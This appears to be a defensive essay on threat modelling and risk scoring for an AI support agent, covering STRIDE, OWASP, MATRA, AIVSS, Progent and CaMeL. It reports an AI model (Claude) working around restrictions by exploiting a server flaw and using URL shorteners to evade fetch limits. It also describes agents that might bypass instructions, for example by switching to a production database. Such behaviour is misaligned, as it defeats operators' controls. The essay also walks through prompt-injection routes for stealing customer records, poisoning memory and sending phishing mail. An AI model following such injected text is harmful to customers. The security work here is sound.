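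| The agent sends customers phishing messages from the developer's address | Any entrance, model, email | OWASP ASI02, tool misuse |
| A new version of the email plugin copies the mailbox to its author | Plugin, gateway | OWASP ASI04, supply chain vulnerabilities |
| An intruder reads customers' details in the agent's logs | Gateway, logs | MAESTRO layer 5, data leakage through observability |
| The agent cancels paid bookings by mistake and sets off refunds | Model, shell, database, payment program | OWASP ASI08, cascading failures |

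An attacker needs no database skills to cause the heavy query. They could instruct the agent in their text to pair every booking with every other booking, which gives about n² rows for n bookings, or about ten billion rows for 100,000 bookings.

The email plugin shows what a catalogue can add. Van hamme and colleagues choose four threat sources: a malicious customer, a competitor, an opportunistic outsider and accidents. They do not include suppliers, although the plugin is a community extension that handles every support message. Anyone who reached ASI04 in OWASP's list would have to ask who maintains the plugin.

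Two entries in the Top 10 yield no threats for this system. ASI07 covers messages between agents, and there is only one agent here. ASI09 covers agents whose polished explanations persuade a person to approve something harmful, but the booking agent doesn't ask for approval. ASI09 would become relevant if the developer later added an approval step, so the team should keep a note of it.

The catalogues overlap heavily. OWASP's Top 10 lists the attack in the table's first row under agent goal hijack and tool misuse. Huang has near-identical entries in layer 7 (agent goal manipulation and agent tool misuse). A team that imported every catalogue into its ticket system would record the same problem four or five times under different names. It is better to keep one entry for each attack path and list all its labels there. The overlap is also only weak evidence that the catalogues are complete,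 because the same people work on several of them. Apostol Vassilev, the first author of NIST's draft, was on the expert review board for OWASP's Top 10.

### Does STRIDE suffice for agents?

Most of these catalogues were created to fill perceived gaps in older methods. Huang accepts STRIDE as a starting point but thinks it is too narrow to cover data poisoning and other attacks on machine learning, and that it handles autonomous behaviour and interactions between agents poorly. *ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) adds a seventh category, A for "AI Agent-Specific Attacks", which includes prompt injection, unsafe tool calls and the misuse of an agent's memory. Its software reads a diagram and proposes threats in all seven categories.

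The opposing view is that STRIDE's six categories are still enough if the team draws the agent properly. STRIDE sorts threats by their effect, such as altered data or stolen privileges, and agents haven't obviously added a new effect. Prompt injection is a method that an attacker can use for any of the six. Novack (2025) set out to extend STRIDE in *Agentic AI Security*, but his results also give a rough count of how many threats it already covers. He sorted 25 threats from two OWASP lists into the six categories and two new ones, "lack of accountability" and "misunderstanding", and 18 of the 25 (72%) fit the original six. Lack of accountability, which means that nobody can tell who is responsible for an action, is also close to STRIDE's repudiation category.

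Poisoned memory is a good test case. Suppose a customer's email tells the agent to remember that refund requests from a certain address are always approved, and the agent saves this as a note. Weeks later, it reads the note and pays a refund requested from that address.

If the diagram shows the agent as a single circle, STRIDE reveals little, because the agent's memory is hidden inside. Drawing memory as a separate data store makes the team ask who could tamper with it. The team also has to recognise that, even if only the agent writes to memory directly, its input can determine what it writes, so anyone who can email the agent can, in effect, write to its memory.

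The arrow into memory is also easy to miss, because OpenClaw's two memory tools only search and fetch. Van hamme and colleagues list memory among the things the agent can write to, so the agent must write to it some other way, probably through the file tools.

ASTRIDE does better at first because its description of category A includes memory, so a team working through the category would consider memory. But the label doesn't specify where the hostile text enters or which part to protect. The relevant part of MAESTRO is the data operations layer, where Huang defines data poisoning as the manipulation of *training* data. The booking platform's developer doesn't train anything and could easily conclude that the entry doesn't apply.

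The other test is a trusted agent that an attacker misuses. A customer's email gets the agent to write to all the other customers from the developer's real address, asking them to confirm their passwords on a fake page. This attack falls under at least two STRIDE categories. It is elevation of privilege because the customer can now send mail as the developer, and repudiation because the log records only that the agent sent the messages, so nobody can prove who was behind them. Whether the team notices again depends on the drawing. Labelling the arrow from the customer "text that can trigger any tool" prompts the team to ask what privileges that text could gain, a question they would miss if the label were "support email", which looks like harmless data.

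This would count as an unsafe tool call in ASTRIDE and as tool misuse in MAESTRO. Both labels are accurate, but they also cover an agent that wastes money on pointless searches.

The old categories seem to hold up, provided that the team follows a few drawing rules:

- Show memory, tools and the model as separate parts, with an arrow for every write.
- Trust the model's output only as much as the least trusted text in its input.
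- Label each tool call with the identity it uses.

These rules contain most of what ASTRIDE's category A covers about agents, and a team that has never modelled an agent probably won't know them. For such a team, an extra category is a simple reminder, but it works less well for sorting threats because it mixes methods with effects. For example, the prompt that Bandara and colleagues give their software lists "Spoofing" and "Prompt Injection" as example categories, although an attacker can use one to do the other.

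Van hamme and colleagues use neither. They sort harms by confidentiality, integrity and availability, which is coarser than STRIDE, and take the agent-specific attacks from the catalogues. This works because the method separates the effects of an attack from its techniques.

### When nobody is attacking

Teams tend to read STRIDE as a list of things an attacker might do, but an agent can cause the same harm without an attacker. A seventh category for attacks doesn't fix this separate weakness.

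Van hamme and colleagues give an example in which the developer makes a routine request for the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings more than 90 days old. The agent writes a database command that checks the date but not whether the customer has paid, so it cancels paid bookings too. Customers receive cancellation notices, the payment program tries to refund them, and the dashboard shows the wrong revenue. In an ordinary system, damage on this scale to the records would usually take an attacker, but here it results from one missing condition because nobody checks the agent's work.

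This fits Kohnfelder and Garg's original definition of a threat, which included non-malicious events. It also fits parts of the newer catalogues. According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, tool misuse (ASI02) can result from ambiguous prompts or excessive privileges as well as poisoned inputs.

A mistake isn't the only way for an agent to do harm on its own. It can also understand the task perfectly well and go around a restriction to complete it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour that the company saw in Claude:

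- It exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- It used URL shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact in the cases it had identified, and *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has cut live web access for its internal evaluations. The cases come from a developer's own tests and internal use, so they don't show how often a support agent would behave this way. But they show that a model can treat a restriction as an obstacle to its task, which is reason enough to list the behaviour as a threat.

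US agencies now have a term for the more serious cases. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published by NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, defines an "SI control incident" as an event in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. An agent that follows a prompt injection is acting on instructions, so the agencies don't treat its actions as the primary cause of a control incident. They wrote the document mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but say it may also apply to those that deploy them.

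The distinction is useful for a threat list because the same harm can have three different causes. Customer records could leave the booking platform because a hostile email told the agent to send them, because the agent answered one customer with another's details, or because the agent found a report too large to email and uploaded it to a public file-sharing site. A filter for hostile instructions would help only with the first, since the other two contain none. A limit on where the agent can send data would help with all three, though it wouldn't stop the agent from sending one customer's details to another customer it is allowed to write to.

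Van hamme and colleagues include accidents as a threat source, but only those caused by hallucination, where the model produces something false or wrong. They judge accidental disclosure of customer records not applicable, which is hard to defend for an agent that answers customers by email and has access to everyone's bookings. They also don't rate the capability of an accidental source. That makes sense for hallucination, but less so for workarounds, because a more capable model will find more of them.

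The agencies advise organisations to expect that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". For the booking platform, that means checking the drawing again for restrictions that only work if the agent doesn't look for a way around them. For example, the developer might tell the agent to test a fix only on the staging copy of the database. If that copy is down, the agent could use the production database instead, because the password is in a file it can read.

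## Ranking the threats and choosing controls

The booking platform's list already has eight threats, and a developer who works alone can't deal with them all at once. Van hamme and colleagues rank harmful outcomes by how likely they are and how badly they would hurt the business. They took the approach from NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012). Organisations that follow the guide estimate how likely a threat is to arise and how likely it is to do harm if it does, then combine the two. NIST offers sample tables but doesn't prescribe a formula, so Van hamme and colleagues drew up their own.

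### MATRA's scales and tables

MATRA grades impact as Low, Moderate or High. Low means limited harm and an easy recovery. Moderate means noticeable losses and a recovery that takes effort and extra resources. High means major disruption or serious damage to finances or reputation, with a long recovery or none.

The likelihood calculation begins with a single attack route, such as hidden instructions in a support email. The team compares the attacker's technical capability with the skill that the route demands. The result is the capability fit:

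| Attacker's capability | Route needs low skill | Route needs moderate skill | Route needs high skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Moderate | Low |
| Moderate | High | High | Moderate |
| High | High | High | High |

The team then estimates how likely the route is to succeed against the controls already in place. If no control affects the route, the answer is High. A second table combines this estimate with the capability fit to give the likelihood of the route:

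| Capability fit | Low chance of success | Moderate chance of success | High chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Moderate | Low | Moderate | High |
| High | Moderate | High | High |

An attacker usually has to achieve more than one objective and can reach each of them by several routes. The remaining steps follow the attack tree:

- likelihood of an objective = the highest likelihood among its routes
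- likelihood of the outcome = the lowest likelihood among its objectives
- risk = likelihood × impact, where Low counts as 1, Moderate as 2 and High as 3

An objective takes the highest value because an attacker will choose the easiest route. The outcome takes the lowest because the attack fails unless every objective succeeds. The possible results are:

| Likelihood | Low impact | Moderate impact | High impact |
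|---|---|---|---|
| High | 3 (Moderate) | 6 (High) | 9 (Very High) |
| Moderate | 2 (Low) | 4 (Moderate) | 6 (High) |
| Low | 1 (Very Low) | 2 (Low) | 3 (Moderate) |

NIST also bases likelihood on whether the attacker intends to attack and would pick this target. Van hamme and colleagues consider these factors only when they decide which attackers to include. After that, a competitor who might attempt an attack once in ten years counts the same as one who tries every week. NIST's likelihoods also refer to a period, such as the next six months, and a team using MATRA could usefully specify one too.

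### The customer who wants other customers' data

The first threat on the list is a customer whose email makes the agent send out other customers' records. Van hamme and colleagues rate the impact High because leaking personal data has regulatory consequences, and they rate the customer's capability Low. The customer's two objectives are to manipulate the model and to get the data out.

Manipulating the model is the easy part of the attack, because hiding instructions in an attachment takes little skill and the agent has to read customers' emails to do its job. This objective is rated High, and none of the controls that Van hamme and colleagues consider changes that rating.

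They discuss four ways for the data to leave. The first four rows of this table show how likely each one is to succeed against the controls, and the rest show the resulting scores:

| | Default | Container without network | Container, recipient allow-list and output sanitisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload by shell command | High | Low | Low |
| Email | High | High | Low |
| Image in a Telegram reply, which loads by itself | High | High | Low |
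| Link in a Telegram reply, which somebody has to click | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Objective: get the data out | High | High | Low |
| Objective: manipulate the model | High | High | High |
| Likelihood of the theft | High | High | Low |
| Risk | 9 | 9 | 3 |

The recipient allow-list contains the only addresses the agent may write to. In output sanitisation, software removes or rewrites web addresses containing hidden data before the agent's reply reaches Telegram.

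The container blocks the shell upload but leaves email and the Telegram image open, so the risk stays at 9. Without the container, the allow-list and sanitisation would also leave it at 9, because the shell upload would still work. No single control or pair of controls lowers the score, so a manager who approves controls one at a time, according to how far each lowers it, would reject all three.

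### Why a sandbox can satisfy a checklist

Suppose a business that takes bookings through the platform sends the developer a security questionnaire that includes the question "Does the AI agent run in a sandbox?" The developer can truthfully answer yes and attach the setting that cuts off the container's network, and an auditor could confirm it, but the risk of theft would still be 9.

The sandbox can work as designed and still not prevent the theft, which doesn't need the container's network. The agent runs the database command inside the container, and the results go back to the model as ordinary tool output, which can't be blocked without making the tool useless. The gateway, which is outside the container, then sends the email.

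The calculation also assumes a container with no network access, which is simpler than a real one would be. Van hamme and colleagues note that the agent's tool needs access to the database, and a container with no network can't reach a database on another machine. The developer would have to make an exception for that connection. If the exception also allowed connections to other addresses, the shell upload would work again.

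The risk depends on every route to the harm, but a checklist question covers only one control. NIST uses the term "threat shifting" for attackers changing their plans to get around a safeguard, and expects the more sophisticated ones to tend towards the easiest route. A more useful question for the questionnaire would be which routes a customer's record could leave by once the agent has read it, and what blocks each one. The container is still worth having for another threat on the list, since it can keep a destructive shell command from reaching the rest of the workstation.

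### The mistaken database update

The same method works for accidents, such as the agent cancelling paid bookings by mistake. Such a mistake does damage only if the agent writes a wrong command and that command changes the data.

Van hamme and colleagues rate the likelihood of a wrong command as Moderate. The second condition is High because the agent can change anything in the database. Multiplying the lower of these two ratings, Moderate (2), by the High impact (3) gives a risk of 6. If the agent uses a read-only account, it can't change the database, so the second condition drops to Low and the risk to 3.

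Accidents have no attacker, so capability fit doesn't apply. Van hamme and colleagues replace it with the likelihood of the mistake, and they don't use the combination table, which would turn Moderate and High into High. They cap the result at Moderate, since a mistake can't do harm more often than it happens. NIST's sample table lacks this cap, so a threat that is unlikely to arise but almost certain to do harm when it does gets a Moderate overall likelihood. The FAIR Institute's *Fixing NIST 800-30* finds a "logic failure" in the way NIST combines the two estimates, using the example of a website that can't go down from denial-of-service attacks more often than they occur. The cap therefore seems right, but it means MATRA scores accidents and attacks by different rules, so a score of 6 doesn't mean quite the same thing for both.

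The impact rating is also debatable. Van hamme and colleagues rate accidental damage to the database as Moderate and deliberate damage as High. MATRA gives the outcome the highest rating from any source, so the accident also counts as High. If the accident kept its Moderate rating, its risk would start at 4 and fall to 2.

With a read-only account, the agent can no longer cancel bookings, even when the developer wants it to. The account also only helps if the developer deletes the old password from the file in the agent's workspace. Van hamme and colleagues suggest instead that the database hold back each change until a person confirms it. The agent could then still cancel bookings, but the developer would have to notice that the command would cancel 400 bookings rather than 40.

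The heavy query that stops bookings is a third threat to the same database, and it needs different controls again. Van hamme and colleagues lower that risk from 9 to 3 with a time limit on queries, a check that rejects expensive ones and a cap on connections. Applying their ratings to each combination gives:

| Controls | Data theft | Mistaken update | Heavy query |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 6 | 9 |
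| Container without network | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Container, allow-list and output sanitisation | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Read-only database account | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| Limits on queries | 9 | 6 | 3 |

### Are the lower scores right?

Van hamme and colleagues concede that their likelihoods rest on expert judgement, but argue that the coarse scales limit the room for error and that others can check the ratings because a team records one for every part of the attack tree. They also suggest using results from attack tests and logs. The tables are public, so outsiders can check the scores, and some of them are hard to justify.

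In the combination table, a route with a High capability fit never drops below Moderate, however strong the control. The data theft can therefore fall to 3 only if using the exits takes at least moderate skill, but Van hamme and colleagues write that the attack requires no technical sophistication beyond a convincing message. If the exits need only low skill, they end up at Moderate and the risk at 6. The heavy query has the same problem. Its attacker is a competitor of moderate capability, so a final score of 3 would require the attack to take high skill, and it doesn't. The error is probably more in the table than in the 3, because a database that stops every query after five seconds will stop experts' queries as well as beginners'.

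The browser is a bigger problem. Van hamme and colleagues mention that the container does not close its exits, yet they rate every exit as Low once they have dealt with email and Telegram. Neither control covers the browser, so the risk is still 9 if it stays open.

The allow-list may not work either, because it has to include the customers the agent answers, and this attacker is a customer. OWASP describes an attack in which an email makes an agent look for sensitive information, send it in a reply and delete the original email. An allow-list that includes the attacker wouldn't block that reply.

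Limiting what the agent can read would be better. While the agent handles one customer's email, the database could return only that customer's records. The attacker would then have a third objective, reaching other customers' records, and the open exits would matter much less.

### Coarse scales and routes that add up

MATRA can produce only six scores: 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9. Eight of the booking platform's nine outcomes have a High impact and can score only 3, 6 or 9, so many of them will tie.

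Finer scales separate threats less than the number of possible scores suggests. *STRIDE-AI* (2026) multiplies likelihood by impact on scales from 1 to 5, which allows 14 different scores, but then sorts them into four bands. *Securing Agentic AI* (Zambare, Thanikella and Liu, 2025) multiplies ratings for likelihood, impact and ease of exploitation. Its ten threats to a network-monitoring agent have only four different scores, and four threats tie at 12.

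When threats tie, NIST suggests comparing how soon the harm would come, how often it could recur and whether one event would set off others. On the booking platform, the theft of secrets from the workspace would then rank near the top, because the attacker would get the database password and might no longer need the agent.

A team can make the grades less arbitrary by tying them to numbers. On NIST's sample scale, an accident is Moderate if it happens one to ten times a year and High if it happens ten to a hundred times. Suppose the agent gets one in 500 database changes wrong. At 1,000 changes a year, it makes two mistakes, which is Moderate. At 20,000 changes a year, it makes 40, which is High, although its error rate is the same.

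The rule that an objective takes the rating of its highest-rated route can understate the chance of success, because it doesn't account for the number of routes. If an attacker can try four independent exits, each with a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%, but the rule gives 30%. The rule for combining objectives can overstate the chance of success. If an attack needs two independent objectives, each with a 50% chance, both succeed only 25% of the time, but the rule gives 50%.

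Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that several moderate routes together may make the risk higher than the score. They partly address this by looking at all the feasible routes as well as the easiest one, and they leave a formal method for later. In this wider view, the container does count as progress because it closes one of the routes. They don't report a number for this wider view in the booking example, so a team might count how many routes are still Moderate or High.

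### A comparison with OWASP's AIVSS

MATRA scores an outcome, while AIVSS, OWASP's scoring system for weaknesses in AI agents, scores a single flaw. Under version 0.8, from 2026, an assessor first rates the flaw from 0 to 10 with CVSS, the software industry's usual system for rating vulnerabilities. The assessor then gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of ten features. They are autonomy, tools, control by natural language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, lasting memory, changing identities, interaction with other agents and the ability to modify itself. The formulas are:

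- uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of the ten ratings ÷ 10) × threat multiplier
- AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent controls, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

Suppose the flaw behind the data theft has a CVSS score of 8.7. The booking agent might get 7 out of 10 for its features. It acts autonomously, has powerful tools and keeps a long-term memory, which raise the score, but it has a fixed identity and works with no other agents, which keep the score down. The uplift is 1.3 × 0.7 × 0.97, or about 0.88, so the AIVSS score without controls is 9.6, in the Critical band.

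An assessor could easily mistake the container for a partial mitigation, which OWASP defines to include controls that exist but are incomplete. The score would then fall to 8.0, in the High band, although the customer can still steal the data by email. A careful assessor would keep the factor at 1, which is OWASP's default unless the assessor can show that the controls materially reduce the risk. But an assessor has to check the routes by which data can leave to know that the container doesn't materially reduce the risk, and the formula doesn't require this check.

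*Beyond the Mandate* (2026) avoids this problem by leaving controls out of the score. It applies an earlier version of AIVSS to 48 threats against AP2, a protocol for payments by AI agents, and eight of them reach the High band.

AIVSS doesn't separate threats any better than MATRA. OWASP rates seven of its ten examples Critical and warns against treating a 9.7 as worse than a 9.4. AIVSS is probably most useful to a company that has many agents and already ranks its other software flaws with CVSS. MATRA is better for choosing controls for one agent because it shows which routes are still open.

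### Mitigate, avoid, transfer or accept

The team still has to decide what to do about each risk. OWASP lists the same four responses as Shostack, though it uses "avoid" where he uses "eliminate".

The developer can mitigate the data theft by making just one of the attacker's objectives unlikely, but this requires closing every route to that objective. The attacker's objective of manipulating the model is a poor place to start, because one route to it is the support email that the agent exists to read. The database and the ways data can leave the system are more promising.

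The developer could avoid the risk by giving the agent no access to the database while it handles support email. The agent could then answer general questions, but the developer would have to look up bookings by hand. For a small platform that gets a few booking emails a day, that may be less work than building and maintaining three controls.

Insurance can transfer part of the cost of a breach, but it doesn't make the theft less likely, and the insurer can't get the customers' data back.

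In MATRA, any outcome with a High impact scores at least 3, which counts as Moderate. A company that refused to accept any risk above Low could therefore never give an agent access to customers' records. In practice, somebody has to accept the residual risk, and the person who wants the agent running should not make that decision alone.

According to NIST, "authorizing officials" in US federal agencies make such decisions, guided by the organisation's overall tolerance for risk. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a scoring framework with examples from finance, requires the head of the business line to assign the impact rating and the chief risk officer or a delegate to countersign it. OWASP recommends that a committee of security, privacy and engineering staff classify each agent as High, Moderate or Low risk. The riskier agents would then need approval from a senior board or a release committee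 before they go live.

The booking platform's developer has nobody to countersign the risk ratings. The developer benefits from the agent, while the customers would suffer most from a leak and have no say. One remedy is to write down a limit before calculating any scores, such as "no risk above 3 where customers' data is involved". The developer could also pay an outsider to review the ratings, starting with those that lowered a score.

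The supplier's documentation is a useful starting point for the record. OpenClaw's *MITRE ATLAS framework* lists threats with their current mitigations, residual risk and recommendations. For an attacker who scans the internet for exposed gateways, it rates the residual risk Medium because anyone can find a public gateway. The entry doesn't name anyone who accepts the risk, and a supplier can't accept it on its users' behalf, so the developer has to add a name, a date, the reason for accepting the risk and the changes that would reopen the decision. OWASP also recommends a new assessment when new kinds of attack appear.

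## Writing the controls so that software enforces them

The ranking pointed to a recipient allow-list to limit data theft and a read-only database account to limit mistaken updates. A programmer can't build either control from its name alone. For example, "allow-list" doesn't specify who is on the list, who may change it or what happens to an email it blocks.

### Two rules in full

An enforceable rule has six parts. The subject is whoever is acting, the action is what they are trying to do, and the condition is when they may do it. The rule also needs an enforcement point, a behaviour on failure for when the check refuses or can't run, and an owner who answers for it. For the booking platform, the two rules could look like this:

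| Part | Recipient allow-list | Read-only database account |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The agent, while it handles one customer's support email | The same |
| Action | Send an email | Read booking records |
| Condition | The only recipient is the address on file for that customer, with no copies or attachments | The records belong to that customer, and the account has no right to add, change or delete anything |
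| Enforcement point | A mail relay, a small program that alone holds the mail password | The database, with the gateway supplying the customer number |
| On failure | Hold the draft and alert the developer | Return an error and pass the email to the developer |
| Owner | The developer | The developer |

In a larger company, the head of customer support might own the mail rule and a database administrator the other.

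A rule's subject has to include whom the agent is working for. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe an agent that has broad write access so that it can install software patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it, even though the insider has no right to delete them. A rule whose subject was just "the patching agent" would allow the deletion. The booking agent also works for two kinds of people, so it needs one set of rules for customers' emails and another for jobs that the developer sends over Telegram.

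The mail rule requires the software to send replies to the address on file, because people can forge a sender's address and an email can carry a separate reply address. If the agent could reply to whoever sent the email, an attacker could write in a victim's name, set the reply address to their own and receive the victim's bookings. Using the address on file sends the reply to the victim instead, who just gets a puzzling email.

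The mail rule therefore depends on the database rule. If the agent could edit customer records, a hostile email could make it change the address on file, and the relay would then approve the attacker's address. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a defence that checks where sensitive values come from, similarly lets an agent write to the records used in those checks only if the platform generated the new value or the value has itself passed a check.

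OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit. By default, the agent's shell commands run on the same workstation as the gateway, so a command that found the mail password could bypass a mail rule in the gateway and send email directly. The relay should run on a different machine, where the agent can't read the password.

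In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, an administrator can make an account's transactions read-only by default, but anyone logged in to that account can switch the setting off with one command. To prevent changes to the data, the administrator has to withhold the account's rights to insert, update and delete. To limit the agent to one customer's records, the gateway has to fill in the customer number from the case it opened when the email arrived. If the agent supplied the number, an attacker could make it supply someone else's. Instead of writing its own database commands for support emails, the agent then calls a lookup tool, which the gateway runs.

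### A policy that refuses by default

In pseudocode, the policy for support emails is short:

```
decide(call, case):            # the gateway fills in "case"
    if case is missing, closed or more than 1 hour old:
        return REFUSE

    if call.tool == "send_reply"
       and call.to == [address_on_file(case.customer)]
       and call.cc, call.bcc and call.attachments are empty
       and case.replies_sent < 3:
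           return ALLOW

    if call.tool == "look_up_bookings"
       and call.customer == case.customer:
           return ALLOW

    return REFUSE

if decide() crashes or takes over 2 seconds: REFUSE
```

The developer can choose other numbers. The final "return REFUSE" matters most, because it refuses any action the rules don't cover. No rule mentions the browser or the shell, so the agent can't use either while it handles a customer's email. That closes the browser exit, which the scoring in the previous section left out. OpenAI warns that an update may add a write function to a read-only connector. Under this policy, a new "forward" function in the email plugin wouldn't work until the developer wrote a rule for it. If the policy allowed everything it didn't forbid, the developer would have to notice the update in order to block the function.

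The policy doesn't check the wording of a reply, so the agent can still give a customer wrong information or promise a refund that the platform doesn't owe. The policy also doesn't check the agent's ordinary replies to the developer, which aren't tool calls. Blocking the Telegram image that leaks data through its web address therefore still requires separate output sanitisation.

### How far each measure depends on the model

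Teams have many other measures to choose from, and the most useful way to rank them is by how much they rely on the model behaving well. From most to least reliant:

| Measure | What has to go right | What is left for an attacker who controls the model's output |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | The agent's model obeys them | Anything the tools allow |
| Classifiers that filter text | Another model recognises the attack | Anything the tools allow, once the text is through |
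| Human approval | A person spots the problem in what they see | Whatever the person approves |
| Checks on each tool call | The rule is right and every call passes through it | Permitted calls, and any route around the check |
| Limits in the operating system, network or database | Someone configured them correctly | Whatever fits within the limits |

OpenAI similarly distinguishes enforced controls, such as a payment limit, from advisory checks, such as a second model that reviews what the agent is about to do. It accepts advisory checks for flagging unclear cases, but not as the only protection against something that must never happen automatically.

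Instructions and classifiers are still worth having because they take little effort to add and reduce the number of attacks that reach the other layers. But attackers who adapt have often got past filters, for example by rewording an attack until it works.

The bottom two rows differ mainly in coverage. A check on tool calls can use details that aren't available to the operating system, such as which customer wrote the email. A network limit can't use those details, but it also applies to a program that the agent wrote and ran itself. The booking platform needs both, because the mail rule works only if the barrier keeps the agent away from the mail password.

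### Human approval as a control

Approval sits in the middle of the ranking because software can block an action until a person answers, but it can't make the person pay attention. If the booking developer approved every reply, at ten a day, that would be 3,650 approvals a year. Nearly all the replies would be harmless, and the developer would probably stop reading them within weeks.

Several details decide whether the wait is worth anything:

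- The software should build the request from the actual tool call. OpenAI advises giving reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination. A summary by the model could be part of the attack.
- The software should store the call that the person approved and run that exact copy. Otherwise the model could get approval for one recipient and send to another.
- An unanswered request should expire as a refusal.
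- The agent should have no way to approve its own requests, for instance by opening the approval page in its browser.

ASD's ACSC and its partners suggest that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that a person also approve high-stakes ones. Several agents are better than one if they see different information. If they all read the same hostile email, the text that fooled one may fool the rest. The agencies also advise holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it, which is a good use of approval because such requests should be rare.

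### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives teams a quick way to tell whether an agent can work without supervision. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

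An agent that needs all three should not operate autonomously. It needs human approval or another reliable check, or it has to start a new session that doesn't carry over the text it has read so far.

The booking agent has all three. Removing A would mean reading email only from trusted senders, which is useless for customer support. Removing B would mean answering without the database. C is therefore the one to restrict, and Meta accepts an agent that can write only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the message. The email assistant from earlier meets the rule this way because its credential lets it save drafts but not send them.

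The allow-list also appears to meet it but doesn't stop an attacker who is a customer, so B still needs to be limited to one customer's records. Because the properties come in degrees, a team that only counts them could restrict C, declare the agent compliant and still lose the data. Memory can also undo the fresh start by bringing back hostile text from an earlier session, so a team should treat memory as an untrustworthy input unless only trusted sessions can write to it.

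Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and doesn't claim that it covers agents' mistakes. An agent with only B and C could still cancel paid bookings because of a badly written command.

### Progent: a policy for each task

The booking policy works because every support email is handled the same way. A general assistant's tasks keep changing, and nobody will write a new policy for each one. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the policy and ordinary software enforces it.

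A Progent rule names a tool, states whether to allow or forbid it, sets conditions on the arguments and gives a fallback. One example allows a Slack message only if the recipient is "alice". The fallback can stop the agent, ask the user or return an error message. The system runs as follows:

1. A model reads the user's request and the list of tools, and writes the first policy. It has seen no outside text yet.
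2. When the agent makes a tool call, the software collects the rules for that tool and puts the "forbid" rules first.
3. The first rule whose conditions match decides the outcome. If none matches, the software blocks the call.
4. After the call, a model decides whether the policy may need an update. It makes this decision without seeing the tool's result, and reads the result only if it then has to write the new policy.
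5. A solver, a program that can prove whether logical conditions are compatible, compares the new policy with the old one. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, the software accepts the new policy P′ automatically only when A(P′) ⊆ A(P). Any other update is an expansion and needs approval.

Shi and colleagues use the example of a user who asks the agent to do whatever an email from Alice says. The first policy allows only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted to Slack, so the policy is updated to allow tools for reading mail and posting, and someone has to approve the update. Once the agent has looked up the right Slack account, the policy narrows to allow posting only to that account, and this change needs no approval. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. No rule allows sending email,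 so the software blocks the call and the agent goes on to post the summary.

The approval step is the weak point, because Alice's request and the attacker's both reach the agent in an email and the person approving has to tell them apart. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in a tool's result may lead the update mechanism to relax the policy. The solver prevents this only if the person approving is prepared to refuse the change.

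Shi and colleagues ran their main tests with every expansion approved automatically, to represent a careless user. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks with planted attacks, the share of successful attacks still fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. On ASB, another benchmark, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. These results show how well a model writes policies, because automatic approval effectively turned off the guarantee against expansion. When the first policy stayed unchanged, 2.5% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, none did. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer's workload was modest.

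A company can add its own fixed rules, which take priority over the model's. But if the fixed rules neither allow nor forbid a call, the model's policy applies. Copying the two "allow" rules therefore wouldn't guarantee that other calls are refused, so the booking developer would also have to add a rule forbidding email to any other address.

The default error message is also questionable because it includes both the reason the software refused the call and a request to try other tools or arguments. This helps an agent that made an honest mistake, but it also encourages the workarounds that Anthropic observed in Claude. A message telling the agent to stop and ask the developer would be safer when the refusal protects customer data.

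### CaMeL: a plan that outside text can't change

CaMeL, a design from 2025, uses two models so that the one that decides what to do never reads outside text. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe the steps:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a program that calls them.
2. An interpreter runs the program. It keeps the tools' results in variables that the privileged model can't see.
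3. When the program needs something from free text, it passes the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. The labels, known as capabilities, stay attached to anything computed from that value.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy for that tool.

For a support email, the program might be:

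```
email  = get_email(case)
number = quarantined("find the booking number", email.text)
record = look_up_booking(number)
reply  = quarantined("draft an answer", email.text, record)
send_email(to=email.sender, text=reply)
```

Suppose the email contains hidden instructions to fetch every customer's records and send them to another address. The quarantined model may try to follow them, but it can only return text. The program has no code that fetches other records or sends anything to another address, and the email cannot add any.

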